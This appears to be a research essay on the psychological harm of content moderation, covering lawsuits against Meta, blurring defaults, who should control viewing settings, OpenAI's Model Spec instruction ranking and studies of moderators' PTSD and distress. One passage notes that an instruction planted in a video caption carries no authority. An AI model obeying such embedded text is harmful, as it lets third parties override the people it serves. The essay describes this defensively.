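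Both have continued through 2026. Capital FM (2026) reported that a judge postponed a ruling due on 12 February. In November, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, still described the dispute as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the welfare of people it never formally employed. Muthoni's report concerns a newer suit, in which 30 workers say they had to label sexual and violent footage, some of it from Meta's smart glasses, to train AI. In Spain, a union wants a Barcelona court to annul the 2,062 layoffs, which it says were retaliation against workers who had taken legal action, some of them over psychological harm. Meta's lawyer called its relationship with the contractor "purely commercial". The court heard the case in September 2026 and gave no date for a decision.

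### Who owes the duty, and what a blur might replace

When the operator is the employer or supplies the employer, the operator decides how the video opens. It therefore matters little that the assistant itself hires nobody, sets no quota and has no duty to provide a safe workplace. A company can also have good reason to build in protection for people it doesn't employ. Manufacturers of table saws fit blade guards, although few of the carpenters who use the saws work for them.

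The objection is stronger when the assistant is general-purpose. Suppose a freelance journalist uploads a video of a massacre. She has no employer, and the company that built the assistant knows nothing about her deadlines or contract, so the argument from weak consent hardly applies to her. The case for protective defaults then rests mostly on the need for some initial setting, which supports, at most, a blur that she can turn off permanently.

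A default can also become a rule in practice. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) cites medical reports filed in the Kenyan litigation that describe managers tracking activity to the minute and cutting the time per item from 70 seconds to 50. Managers who monitor work that closely could also count how often each moderator lifts the blur, and moderators would soon learn to leave it on. A 95 per cent accuracy target would push them the other way, towards lifting it every time. The choice would remain the moderator's only if the tool let her lift the blur in one step without giving a reason, saved her preference and kept the record from her managers. Without those conditions, the blur may be fixed in practice, and the case against fixed obscuring would then apply to it.

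The most worrying possibility is that blurring replaces better protections. A grey filter costs a company almost nothing and managers can show it to journalists and judges, while higher pay, slower queues and psychiatrists are expensive. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 African moderators, interviewed 15 of them, and connected the moderators' distress to expired work permits, toxic workplaces, poor pay and wellness programmes that didn't help. They argue that researchers who want to help moderators need to look beyond the design of tools. TBIJ's *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025), based on interviews with about 100 moderators and other safety workers, suggests that a pay rise may be the most fundamental remedy. Meta's outsourced moderators in Ghana earned a base wage of £65 a month.

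If the moderator can lift the blur, the company might even shift the blame to her. It could answer a claim for PTSD by saying that she had turned the protection off, just as it could produce the form she signed.

Supporters of defaults can reply that their own principle rules out the swap, because an employer who greys out the clips without first asking which of them a person needs to see has skipped the top of the hierarchy. Moderators in the African study asked for better technology as well as better care and conditions. PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* says that the *Scola* settlement also required vendors to provide sessions with licensed counsellors alongside the improved tools. But Facebook agreed to that package under threat of a trial, so it is poor evidence of what a company would do unprompted.

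All of this assumes that the measures work. An extractor belongs in the hierarchy because it reduces the vapour people breathe, which an instrument can measure. The hierarchy doesn't establish whether showing blood in grey leaves moderators with fewer intrusive memories than showing it in red. If it doesn't, the filter isn't a control. Filtering could also do harm if moderators replayed a blurred clip three times to find the wound, or if an employer raised the quota because the work now looked safer. Even if the filter helped, a slightly better mood at the end of the shift might not justify up to eight minutes a day of clicking, especially if the blur also caused mistakes.

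## The case for letting the worker or the employer decide

Even if blurring helps some moderators, an assistant has little information for deciding when to use it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation" or what safeguards exist outside it. An assistant can't tell whether a moderator is seeing a counsellor later that day, or whether a colleague has offered to take the next clip.

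One alternative is to let the worker control the settings. Another is to let her employer control them as part of its duty of care, its obligation to take reasonable steps to keep her safe at work. The two approaches often lead to the same settings, but they conflict when an employer does not let a moderator turn off blurring, or turns it off when she wants it on.

### The worker at the controls

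People differ so much in what distresses them that nobody else could choose a moderator's settings well. One content worker interviewed for Zhang and colleagues' *AURA* viewed images unfiltered to understand their context, while another needed them in black and white. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) reports interviews with 11 people who moderate CSAM. One of them, a dog owner, found bestiality the hardest material to work on. Some found text more disturbing than images, the reverse of what Woodhams and Duran's theory would suggest. An employer who blurred every picture but left the text alone would not shield them from what disturbs them most.

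Having control may itself also protect people. In *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, a chapter on designing review tools, Mihalache and Szostak (2025) cite research linking high demands and little say over one's work to depression and loss of self-esteem. A blur the worker can't lift takes away one more decision, so it could undo some of its own benefit. They conclude that blurring, greyscale and muting "must be optional and well-built", because people won't use a slow or clumsy tool. Their design advice draws largely on other jobs, such as assembly-line work, and they acknowledge that direct research on moderators has barely begun.

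Moderators' accounts support the point about optional tools. Spence, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*, used the same 11 interviews to ask how people cope. The interviewees thought blurring software got in the way of accurate work. One had never used it, explaining, "I feel like I might miss something." This worry wasn't based on experience, but it is reasonable for someone who has to meet an accuracy target.

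The moderators preferred to mute the sound, shrink the picture and stop watching as soon as they had confirmed that an item was CSAM. One estimated a video's effect at "maybe five per cent" without the voices and 105 per cent with them. A moderator can restore the sound or enlarge the picture whenever she needs to hear or see more. Stopping early suits CSAM better than other material, because a few seconds may be enough to confirm it, whereas the deciding detail in the knife video could come at the end.

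Many workers lack basic controls. Of the 67 people in the *AURA* survey, 31 per cent had no way to turn off video and 39 per cent had no tool to group similar items automatically. Zhang and colleagues recruited through technology companies and their suppliers, and 78 per cent of respondents were full-time employees, so casual workers may well have less access to these controls.

Some respondents also had controls they never used. Twenty-four never turned off video even though they could, and 19 never turned off audio. Respondents rated control over playback speed most useful, at 4.1 out of 5. The longer people worked with content without a break, the more useful they tended to find blurring (a correlation of 0.34) and blocking faces (0.48). These correlations are modest, but they are a reason to offer blurring even if most of a team ignores it.

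Zhang and colleagues find the low use of some tools concerning. Some of the 24 people may have needed the picture to reach a decision, so low use doesn't show that all of them were neglecting themselves. But workers do have trouble noticing harm. Several of the moderators Spence and Bifulco describe said the job hadn't affected them, but when questioned further, they always mentioned a past or present difficulty. The effects can build gradually, and Mihalache and Szostak point out that it is hard to monitor your own emotions during a demanding task. They recommend automatic reminders to take a break, with the worker choosing how often the reminders come and how long the breaks last.

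Some workers know how the exposure harms them and accept it. One interviewee felt a responsibility to make sure a child in a video "in some way wasn't on his own", so watched more than the decision required. A manager could reasonably worry about that person, but better information wouldn't change the choice, because it came from moral conviction rather than a misjudged risk.

### The employer's duty

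The argument for letting the employer decide starts from the employer's control over the hazard. A moderator can lift a blur, but she can't lengthen the time allowed for each item, move herself to an easier queue or hire a second reviewer. If her only protection is a set of settings she can change, the employer can leave those working conditions as they are. A participant in one of the *AURA* workshops similarly worried that flexible wellbeing support "leaves it up to" workers to create what the job should provide.

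A moderator who removes a blur in an open-plan office also decides what the people behind her see. One *AURA* interviewee described the shock of walking past colleagues' screens, and the moderators Spence and colleagues interviewed preferred screens that others couldn't easily see. An employer who requires privacy screens and headphones is preventing harm to others, so the objections to paternalism don't apply.

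The interviewees valued the freedom to take a walk or to say they couldn't look at CSAM that day, but they also preferred therapy to be mandatory. These preferences are consistent if mandatory sessions spare people from having to admit they need help. The same reasoning would support opening every clip with the sound off, so that nobody has to ask for it to be muted.

The weakness of letting the employer decide is that its duty of care gives it a reason to slow the work down, but its contracts push it to speed up. Moderators told Spence and Bifulco about managers who brought up missed quotas without seeming to grasp what the moderators had been watching. Managers who had done the job themselves were often more understanding. The moderators also complained that their tools often weren't designed for moderation.

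An employer's authority over what a moderator sees should extend only as far as the duty that justifies it. That duty supports decisions that protect the moderator or other people, but not removing a protection to save time, even though a manager would make both changes on the same settings page. Facebook's arrangement roughly follows this division. The company supplies the tools, and moderators choose whether to blur or greyscale an image (Lewitzka, 2026).

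### How OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions

When a worker and her employer give an assistant conflicting instructions, its developer needs a rule for which one it should follow. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one (OpenAI, 2025).

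| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec itself | Nobody | The ban on sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | OpenAI only | The limits on gore |
| Developer | The operator | OpenAI, through the two levels above | "Keep every frame blurred" |
| User | The person typing | OpenAI and the operator | "Translate all of this" |
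| Guideline | OpenAI | Operators and users, even by implication | Avoiding swear words |

OpenAI also writes some defaults at the developer and user levels, which operators or users can change with an explicit instruction, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it can swear without separate permission. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at guideline level, to empower users and "avoid being paternalistic". If content warnings were a guideline, a moderator reviewing a two-hundredth stabbing wouldn't have to switch them off, because the context would show that she didn't need them.

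Quoted text, uploaded files and the output of other software have no authority unless a valid instruction gives them some. The assistant therefore doesn't have to follow an instruction in a video caption to ignore the violence. A moderator also can't gain her manager's authority by pasting in an email from him, because the email reaches the assistant as part of her message.

OpenAI reserves root rules mostly for preventing catastrophes, physical harm and lawbreaking, and for protecting the ranking of instructions. The distress a clip causes an adult professional isn't on that list, so by OpenAI's own criteria, shielding her from it should be a default that somebody can change. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, much as Mill made an exception for children.

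One of the two rules that bear directly on distressing material is OpenAI's system-level rule that the assistant should not generate extreme gore in text, audio or images, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. Operators and users can't cancel this rule, but either can supply the context that makes an exception apply. The rule isn't clearly meant to shield the person asking, since OpenAI doesn't present it that way and says it is exploring how to allow more gore where the user's age permits.

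Under OpenAI's root-level rules, the assistant should comply with limited requests to transform or analyse material the user has provided, even if it would normally withhold such output. These include requests to translate, summarise or classify the material, and OpenAI lists content moderation and annotation among the legitimate uses. OpenAI reasons that a translation gives a user who already has the material little further power to do harm.

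That argument is sound for misuse, but it doesn't apply to harm to the user. A human rights investigator may have had a recording for weeks without understanding a word of it, so the translation would be her first exposure to what it says. Under the rule, the assistant should still provide the translation. That is the right result for someone who needs to know what the soldiers said, but OpenAI's reason for the rule doesn't address how reading it might affect her.

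The rule has several limits:

- The user has to supply the material itself. A link or a title isn't enough for the assistant to go and fetch something it would otherwise withhold.
- The assistant may not add new disallowed content or work out missing parts. If it has seen only eight frames of a stabbing, it shouldn't invent the wound between two of them.
- The exception lifts only the restrictions on what OpenAI calls restricted and sensitive content. The ban on sexual content involving minors still applies, so a moderator can't use the exception to have such material translated.
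- There is no "good cause" exception for producing new disallowed material, even for research.

The last limit matters most to red-teamers, whose job is to make a model produce such material. OpenAI acknowledges that models without these restrictions can be useful for safety testing, but doesn't want its public models to behave that way.

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, including human agency and care, and changed some defaults, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Details of the levels and exceptions in the 2025 version may therefore have changed.

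### The employer requires blur and the worker wants it off

Suppose the operator has told the assistant to keep all violent frames blurred, and the moderator reviewing the knife video asks to see one clearly. Under the 2025 ranking, the operator's instruction takes priority. In a similar example from OpenAI, an operator has set up a maths tutor to give a schoolchild hints but no solutions, and the child tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The correct response is to keep giving hints, even though the operator is withholding something from the user for the user's own good.

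The rule about transforming material more plausibly permits a full description than entitles the moderator to one. She might argue that, read literally, it entitles her to the description whatever her employer says, because a root-level rule outranks an operator's instructions. But OpenAI presents the rule as an exception to its own restrictions, and elsewhere it lets operators narrow what an assistant does, as when a recipe app declines to discuss sport.

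In many tools, ordinary software blurs the frames, so the model would never have to decide whether to shield the user. OpenAI states explicitly that the Spec covers the model, not the whole product. In such tools, an employer can lock the blur setting without instructing the assistant.

OpenAI lets operators restrict their users partly because it trusts that those who restrict too much will lose out to competitors. That may work for a shopping app, whose users can leave, but a content moderator doesn't choose her review tool, and the company that chooses it may be the one that wants the restriction.

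The worker should be able to get a clear view of any frame she has to judge. Her employer can't reasonably hold her to 95 per cent accuracy on wounds it won't let her see. If it insists on keeping a frame obscured, it should send the item to someone who can see it clearly and leave the result out of her score, though this only moves the exposure to a colleague. The employer has a better claim to decide other viewing settings, such as whether clips play automatically or thumbnails appear in colour. It is also better placed to limit her total exposure in a day, since it can move her to other work when she reaches the limit.

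A softened description is worse than a blur the worker can't remove, because she may not notice the softening. By default, the assistant keeps the text of an operator's instructions private, so she might never learn that her employer had told it to leave out injuries. An employer that gives such an instruction should tell its staff.

### The employer forbids blur and the worker wants it on

Suppose the employer has turned the blur off to keep the queue moving and told the assistant not to offer summaries first, but the moderator asks for both. The employer's instructions, as the operator's, again take priority, because an instruction's rank depends on who gave it, not on whether it protects anyone. OpenAI allows the assistant to object politely to a request that runs against the user's interests, but the blur would still be off.

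In this case, it is easier to decide what should happen than to enforce the decision. The worker wants the protection for herself, so giving it to her isn't paternalistic, and the employer's duty of care also supports it. The employer has an interest in speed, but lifting blurs takes only a few minutes a day, and the employer could lower her target to match.

An employer could have a better reason than speed for requiring images to be shown in colour. A forensic examiner, for example, may need colour to tell a fresh bruise from an old one. In that case, the fair answer is to let her pass the image to a colleague. The moderators interviewed by Spence and colleagues already did this informally. One described co-workers asking, "Can somebody please take it over". An employer can make this a permanent right as long as enough staff are available and the requests don't all go to the same person.

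The companies that make assistants could also guarantee that any user may ask for less, such as an outline before the details. OpenAI could do this at its system level, which is for rules that operators can't override. Users would get the softer version only if they asked for it. The guarantee would be weak if the quota left no time to use it, and it wouldn't apply to blurring done by separate software. An employment contract, a settlement such as the one in *Scola* or a safety regulation could cover both the quota and the blurring.

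### No employer is present

A freelance journalist uploads footage of a massacre to a general-purpose assistant and asks for a translation of what the attackers shout. No employer has given the assistant instructions, so only the company that makes it has more authority over it than she does. Under the 2025 Spec, she should get the translation because she supplied the footage herself and news is one of the contexts in which the assistant may produce gore. The assistant is not allowed to use a link to the footage to retrieve material it would otherwise withhold, or to reconstruct what happened in a missing part of the recording, but these limits are not meant to protect her from distress.

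A freelance journalist has no employer to disagree with her, so the decision is hers. She also has no colleague to hand the recording to and no manager who might notice that she has stopped sleeping. The newspaper that commissioned the story may owe her some care, but it can't see her screen or change her settings.

She could set rules for herself, such as getting an outline before every translation and no more than thirty recordings a day. The outline rule would work well enough, since she can ask for the full text whenever she needs it. The daily limit is harder to keep. Under the 2025 Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so her request for a thirty-first recording would cancel the limit.

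A moderator who wants a limit that she can't remove later in the day can ask her employer to put it in the assistant's operator instructions, which her own requests can't override. The employer would then be using its greater authority over the assistant to carry out her decision. A freelancer would need an editor or a friend to set the limit this way.

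## How much harm exposure does, and what drives it

About a quarter of content moderators score high enough on questionnaires to suggest PTSD, but when clinicians interviewed 19 moderators, they found one current case. The work clearly injures some people, but researchers don't know how many, and they disagree about whether the harm comes mainly from what moderators see or from how employers treat them. An assistant can blur a video but can't raise a salary or renew a work permit, so how much it can protect moderators depends on how much of the harm comes from what they see.

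### Questionnaires and interviews disagree

Gauthier and colleagues carried out two studies with funding from Microsoft. In the larger one, they surveyed 166 moderators through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators were 28 years old on average and spent about three hours a day on distressing material. Among them, 25.9 per cent scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5 per cent above the cut-off for probable depression. More than two-thirds had at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach trouble. The study's higher PTSD figure, 47.8 per cent, covers only the 90 moderators who reported a trauma that fits the DSM-5 definition.

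The smaller study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who did technical support or data labelling and didn't expect to see anything distressing. The groups were similar in age, education and income.

| Above the questionnaire cut-off for | Moderators (19) | Support workers and labellers (26) |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Depression | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Hazardous drinking | 10.5% | 38.5% |

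The sample is so small that the differences in PTSD and depression could easily be due to chance. The rate among people in the same industry who don't moderate is also a sizable fraction of the moderators' rate. But the comparison may understate the harm, because customer support is also stressful, and the drinking figures suggest that the support workers had problems too.

Trainee clinical psychologists, supervised by licensed ones, then interviewed all 45. Five moderators had scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Screening questionnaires tend to produce many false positives when a disorder is uncommon. Suppose that 5 of 100 moderators have PTSD, and that a questionnaire correctly flags four of them but also wrongly flags 19 of the other 95. Then 19 of the 23 people flagged won't have the disorder. The questionnaire also covered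 traumas from any part of a person's life, whereas the interviewers asked specifically about moderation.

Because the sample is so small, a result of one in 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 26 per cent, the rate the questionnaire suggested.

The interviewers did find more illness among moderators, but the most striking comparisons are unreliable. Gauthier and colleagues report a very large difference in the severity of PTSD symptoms. The interviewers rated these symptoms only in people whose exposure met the DSM-5 definition, which included every moderator but just one support worker. The other 25 support workers were evidently scored as zero, so a gap was almost certain. Moderators were also "eight times" as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators had one, and no support workers did. Eleven of the 19 moderators had been through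 major depression at some point, against seven of the 26 support workers, but some of those episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed in depression. Moderators now reported more intrusive memories from work than support workers, though the numbers had been similar at the start.

### Why nobody knows the rate

Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, looked for good measures of the harm. They screened 1,673 papers and found 143 that tested psychological measures in related jobs, such as nursing and social work. Twelve of the measures could be adapted for content reviewers. Researchers had seldom checked such measures in the countries where much of this work takes place. A cut-off that separates ill from healthy people in one country may misclassify people in another, where they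 may describe distress differently.

Gonzalez and Matias also distinguish measures for diagnosing a person from measures for studying a workplace. Clinicians need diagnostic measures to decide on treatment or give evidence in court. Researchers use workplace measures to compare jobs and employers, but a high average on a burnout scale doesn't establish that any particular worker is ill. Many moderators have little chance of a proper diagnosis. Kenya has 0.2 mental health professionals per 100,000 people and India has 0.4, so medical records will miss many cases.

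Surveys of anonymous volunteers may overstate how common distress is among content moderators, because people traumatised by the job may be keener to take part. Earlier research relied on such volunteers, recruited online, and nobody could confirm that they were all moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025) repeated this research in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveying one international company, where 160 of the roughly 200 moderators responded. They found moderate to severe distress in 24.4 per cent of respondents, compared with 34.6 per cent in the earlier research.

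Self-selection may explain part of that drop. But the new group was also younger, more often male and mostly based in Asia, while the largest share of the earlier group was in Europe. The company also passed the survey on to its staff, and moderators may play down their symptoms when a mental health questionnaire comes through their employer, even if it is anonymous. In the same survey, moderators who worried about the confidentiality of the company's wellbeing service were more distressed than those who didn't.

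Employers decide who may study their staff, and Spence and DeMarco point out that much of the research stays inside companies. If a firm found high rates of PTSD, anyone suing it could use the findings as evidence. Published studies may therefore over-represent employers with lower rates and understate the harm, while surveys that recruit through workers' own networks may overstate it.

Woodhams and Duran point out that researchers have studied front-line police officers far more than people who encounter violence only through files and footage. They also cite a study in which 13 per cent of Canadian lawyers had PTSD at some point within eight months. The evidence on red-teamers is limited mostly to interviews and small surveys. Participants in one such survey, by Zhang and colleagues, described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness long after they had seen the material.

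### The Kenyan diagnoses

The most alarming numbers come from the lawsuit by former Facebook moderators in Nairobi. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 people in the claim volunteered for a psychological assessment, and that 81 per cent of those had severe PTSD. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, made the diagnoses, which the moderators' lawyers filed in court in December 2024.

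A senior psychiatrist's assessment is stronger evidence than a questionnaire score. But the people he assessed had chosen to come forward and were suing for compensation, and his reports supported their side. The 81 per cent is therefore better treated as evidence about the claimants than as a rate for moderators in general, though it shouldn't be dismissed. Sama, the outsourcing firm, made all 260 moderators at the site redundant in 2023. If the claimants all came from that group, and nobody outside the 144 had severe PTSD, the rate would still be about 45 per cent. That calculation assumes the diagnoses are correct, which Meta hasn't conceded; it declined to comment on the reports because of the litigation.

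Even accurate diagnoses wouldn't establish what caused the moderators' conditions. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they had stopped the work. By then they had also lost their jobs and spent months in a legal fight with one of the world's largest companies. Unemployment can worsen depression and make it harder to recover from PTSD, but it can't explain memories of a murder video.

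Meta's reply to Stockwell mentions the optional blur and greyscale settings, but it doesn't establish whether the Nairobi moderators had these settings, or time to use them, when they worked there between 2019 and 2023.

Abdelkadir and colleagues also found severe distress among moderators in Africa, without relying on a court case. The 134 moderators they surveyed came from online groups for moderators, and 62 per cent had already left the work. Abdelkadir and colleagues used the same distress questionnaire as Spence and DeMarco, so the two average scores can be compared, although the samples are very different.

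| Group | How researchers or doctors reached them | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 international moderators (Gauthier and colleagues) | Emails to contractors' staff | PTSD questionnaire | 25.9% above cut-off |
| 19 US moderators (Gauthier and colleagues) | Emails, social media, flyers | Clinical interview | 5.3% with current PTSD |
| 160 moderators at one company (Spence and DeMarco) | Through the employer | Distress questionnaire, 0 to 40 | Average 10.7 |
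| 134 African moderators (Abdelkadir and colleagues) | Moderators' online groups | Distress questionnaire, 0 to 40 | Average 21.9 |
| 144 Kenyan claimants (Stockwell) | Volunteers from a lawsuit | Psychiatrist's assessment | 81% with severe PTSD |

A score of 10 or less on the distress questionnaire is in the healthy range, and 25 or more indicates severe distress. The typical moderator at Spence and DeMarco's company scored close to the healthy range, while more than a third of the African moderators scored in the severe range.

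### Evidence that seeing more does more harm

Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content more often were substantially worse off, as we would expect if exposure causes harm. Those who saw it every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the distress questionnaire than those who saw it weekly or monthly, after allowing for age, sex, location and time in the job. They also scored almost 9 points higher on a secondary trauma scale that runs from 17 to 85.

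The data fit a threshold effect at least as well as the dose-response effect Spence and DeMarco describe, which normally means that harm rises with each increase in exposure. Moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly had distress scores only about 0.2 points worse than those who saw it less often. People may cope with occasional exposure but stop coping when it comes every day.

The survey also asked how often moderators saw content *they found distressing*, so two people working through the same queue can give different answers. A moderator who is already depressed may find more of it upsetting, and so report daily exposure and score high on distress, even if she has seen no more violence than her colleague.

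Abdelkadir and colleagues found a similar pattern in Africa. They measured exposure on seven levels, from rarely to several times a day, and each level went with 0.9 more points of distress, so going from the bottom to the top would add about 5.4 points. How much of the gap between the African moderators and Spence and DeMarco's group frequency could explain depends heavily on whether former moderators belong in the comparison. With them included, the African moderators averaged 11.2 points more, and frequency alone could explain less than half of that, which looks like good evidence that something else is harming them. But the 44 current TikTok moderators in the African survey averaged 17.2, only 6.5 points above Spence and DeMarco's group, and frequency could explain most of that difference.

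People's specific fears are better evidence that the material itself does harm. Stockwell describes a Kenyan moderator who became afraid of dotted patterns after seeing an image of maggots coming out of a decomposing hand. A South African who had removed videos of women being raped and killed told Abdelkadir and colleagues that she no longer went for evening walks. Bad management can make people anxious and depressed, but it doesn't explain why their fears match what they saw. We can't tell from these accounts how common such reactions are, but they make it hard to argue that working conditions cause all the harm.

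### Evidence that the amount matters little

The largest study, however, found that people who had examined child sexual abuse material for longer, or who viewed it on more days, had no more symptoms than the rest. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 500 American investigators, forensic examiners and others who see this material at work. In a typical month, 17 per cent of them viewed at least 10,000 still images, and 12 per cent viewed at least 5,000 videos.

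There were two exceptions. People who often saw violence beyond the sexual abuse itself had slightly more post-traumatic symptoms, and those who viewed the most videos had slightly more depression and anxiety. Mitchell and colleagues made about fifty comparisons between kinds of exposure and measures of health, and chance alone would produce two or three findings of that size. The finding about violence is the more likely of the two to be real, because it remained after they accounted for working conditions and coping habits.

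The study is weaker evidence about exposure than its size suggests. Its questions about post-traumatic symptoms referred to any stressful experience in the past month, so one person might have been thinking of an abuse video and another of a divorce. The participants were also mostly police staff, who know why they are viewing the material and can sometimes help rescue a child or convict someone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that civilian moderators may lack some of the things that keep investigators well.

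Gauthier and colleagues also found no clear link between daily hours of distressing content and either PTSD or depression. They suspect that employers had already limited the hours, since most moderators in the study spent around four hours a day or less on such material. So few spent eight hours a day on it that any effect of such long exposure would be hard to detect.

Their estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a serious effect. Among the international moderators who had experienced trauma, each extra hour a day was associated with a score 0.64 points higher on the PTSD questionnaire, but the data are compatible with anything from a small decrease to an increase of 1.91. At the upper end, four more hours a day would add almost 8 points, and a score of 27.5 suggests PTSD.

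Another weakness of the calculation is that it compared moderators whose intrusive memories distressed them equally. If longer hours harm people by making those memories worse, this comparison removes that effect. The "not significant" result therefore leaves open whether longer hours cause harm.

### The conditions of work

The investigators' health was more closely linked to their working conditions than to the amount of CSAM they saw. Investigators had less depression and anxiety and fewer post-traumatic symptoms if they had more control over the work assigned to them, more often learned how a case had ended, or worked for an agency that respected people who do this work or had a wellness programme. These links are modest, and none on its own explains more than about 5 per cent of the differences in symptoms between investigators. Several remained when Mitchell and colleagues considered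 all the factors together. For example, control over assigned work and a wellness programme were still linked to less depression and anxiety.

Knowing how an event ended might help people who view distressing material. An investigator may learn that a child is now safe, but a moderator usually removes a video and never finds out whether the person in it survived.

In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, moderators who thought their workplace cared less about wellness were more depressed but didn't have more PTSD. In the international sample, those who had told fewer people about their job had more depression and more PTSD. Employers also have some influence over whom moderators tell. The African moderators said that non-disclosure agreements kept them from talking to friends and family, and that what they told company counsellors got back to managers.

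Some of the distress in the African interviews came from employment conditions rather than videos, and no viewing tool could have relieved it. One man's work permit had expired while his employer was supposed to be renewing it, and he described his heart failing whenever he saw a police officer. Another had to keep refreshing an empty queue so that the software would record him as busy.

Moderation can also be better than someone's previous job. At Spence and DeMarco's company, 89 moderators had moved from customer support, and half of them said their wellbeing had improved. The material can still do harm, but pay, status and relief from angry customers also affect people's health.

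The strongest predictor of symptoms in Gauthier and colleagues' data, ahead of the material and the workplace, was how often people had negative thoughts, such as "I'm a loser". Ongoing stress and avoidant coping, which includes denial and drinking to forget, were also associated with worse symptoms in most of their analyses. Some of this is close to circular, because thinking of yourself as a loser is part of being depressed, so a questionnaire about such thoughts partly measures the same thing as a depression score.

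The three-month follow-up provides only weak evidence about what drives symptoms. People who had more negative thoughts at the start, or who relied on avoidant coping, had more PTSD and depression symptoms later, but the analysis didn't adjust for the symptoms they already had. Someone who was depressed in June is likely to be depressed in September, so her negative thoughts in June will appear to predict her later depression. The PTSD result also comes from only about two dozen people, some of whom were support workers. Neither hours nor workplace culture predicted symptoms at three months, but the samples were too small to show much about the effect of either.

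### Why these surveys can't settle it

Almost all of this evidence is cross-sectional, which means that researchers measured exposure, conditions and health at the same time. They can see which things occur together but not which came first. For example, Mitchell and colleagues found that investigators who often shrank the images on their screens had more post-traumatic symptoms. This is probably because people who were already struggling shrank the images to make them bearable, not because smaller images cause trauma.

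The same problem affects the findings about work. Depressed people may judge their managers more harshly. Healthier investigators may get more say over their cases because supervisors trust them to cope, which would produce a link between control and good health even if control did not improve health.

Surveys of current staff can also understate harm if the worst-affected moderators quit, because those with long service will then look resilient however much damage the job does. Former TikTok moderators in Africa were more distressed than current ones, by almost 4 points, which is consistent with this explanation. But unemployment could also have increased their distress, and Abdelkadir and colleagues did find less distress among former moderators who had another job.

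Heavy exposure and poor working conditions also tend to have the same cause. An employer that sets a high quota gives a moderator more violent clips to watch, less control over her work and fewer chances to take a break. OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia from the European Union's workplace safety agency, treats traumatic content, management by algorithm and insecure work as a combined risk. To separate the effects of exposure from those of working conditions, researchers would need moderators who see a lot of distressing material under good conditions and others who see little under bad ones, and such groups are hard to find.

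Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, using surveys from an 18-month period. All the moderators had access to a resilience programme, with regular sessions in paid working time on skills such as calming the nervous system. Among the 131 people who answered at all three stages, average secondary traumatic stress went from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, a change small enough to be chance. Burnout rose by about one point, and satisfaction from helping others fell by about one and a half.

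The moderators looked at disturbing material for about a year and, on average, didn't become noticeably more traumatised, which counts against the idea that every moderator steadily deteriorates. But the study can't show whether the programme was responsible, because it had no control group. Savio and colleagues argue that withholding support from some moderators would have been unethical. They could still have learned more by introducing the programme at different sites on different dates.

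The researchers all worked for TaskUs, which runs the programme, although they say they were independent of the people delivering it. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits that might put them at risk, so its moderators aren't typical. The first survey took place up to three months into the job, so anyone harmed in the opening weeks began the study with a raised score. The third survey is missing for 180 people. Some may have left, while others had started too late or chose not to answer. Their average secondary stress at the start was about 21.8, a little higher than that of the people who stayed, so the flat trend may partly reflect who remained.

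A better study would test people before their first violent clip, log what they see, and follow them after they leave the job. Gauthier and colleagues call for this kind of research and for trials that change the workload or the viewing tool and measure the effect. Until someone does this research, the most reasonable reading is that exposure harms some people, particularly when it is daily or violent, and that bad working conditions do further harm and make recovery harder. The evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on either effect.

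### What an assistant could change

If harm depends mainly on how much distressing material a person sees, an assistant could prevent a lot of it. A moderator who can decide half her cases from a short summary has half as many videos to watch. But Spence and DeMarco's results suggest a limit to this benefit. If harm begins when exposure becomes daily, cutting a moderator's load from forty violent clips a day to twenty may achieve little, because she still sees violence every day. Days without any violent clips might help her more, but only the person who assigns the work can arrange them.

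If working conditions cause most of the harm, shielding can bring only a small benefit, and an employer could mistake it for a solution. Investigators with more control over their work were in better health, which lends some support to Mihalache and Szostak's view that blurring should be optional. But Mitchell and colleagues asked about control over assignments, not over how material appears on screen. Their finding is a reason to be cautious about imposing blurring, but it doesn't show that having a choice about blurring improves health.

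The two explanations can also be true in different workplaces. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that once employers cap the hours, the remaining differences between moderators come mostly from support, stress and how they cope. If so, an assistant that reduces exposure would matter most at companies that don't already limit it. Moderators there are also the least likely to have time for a tool that slows them down.

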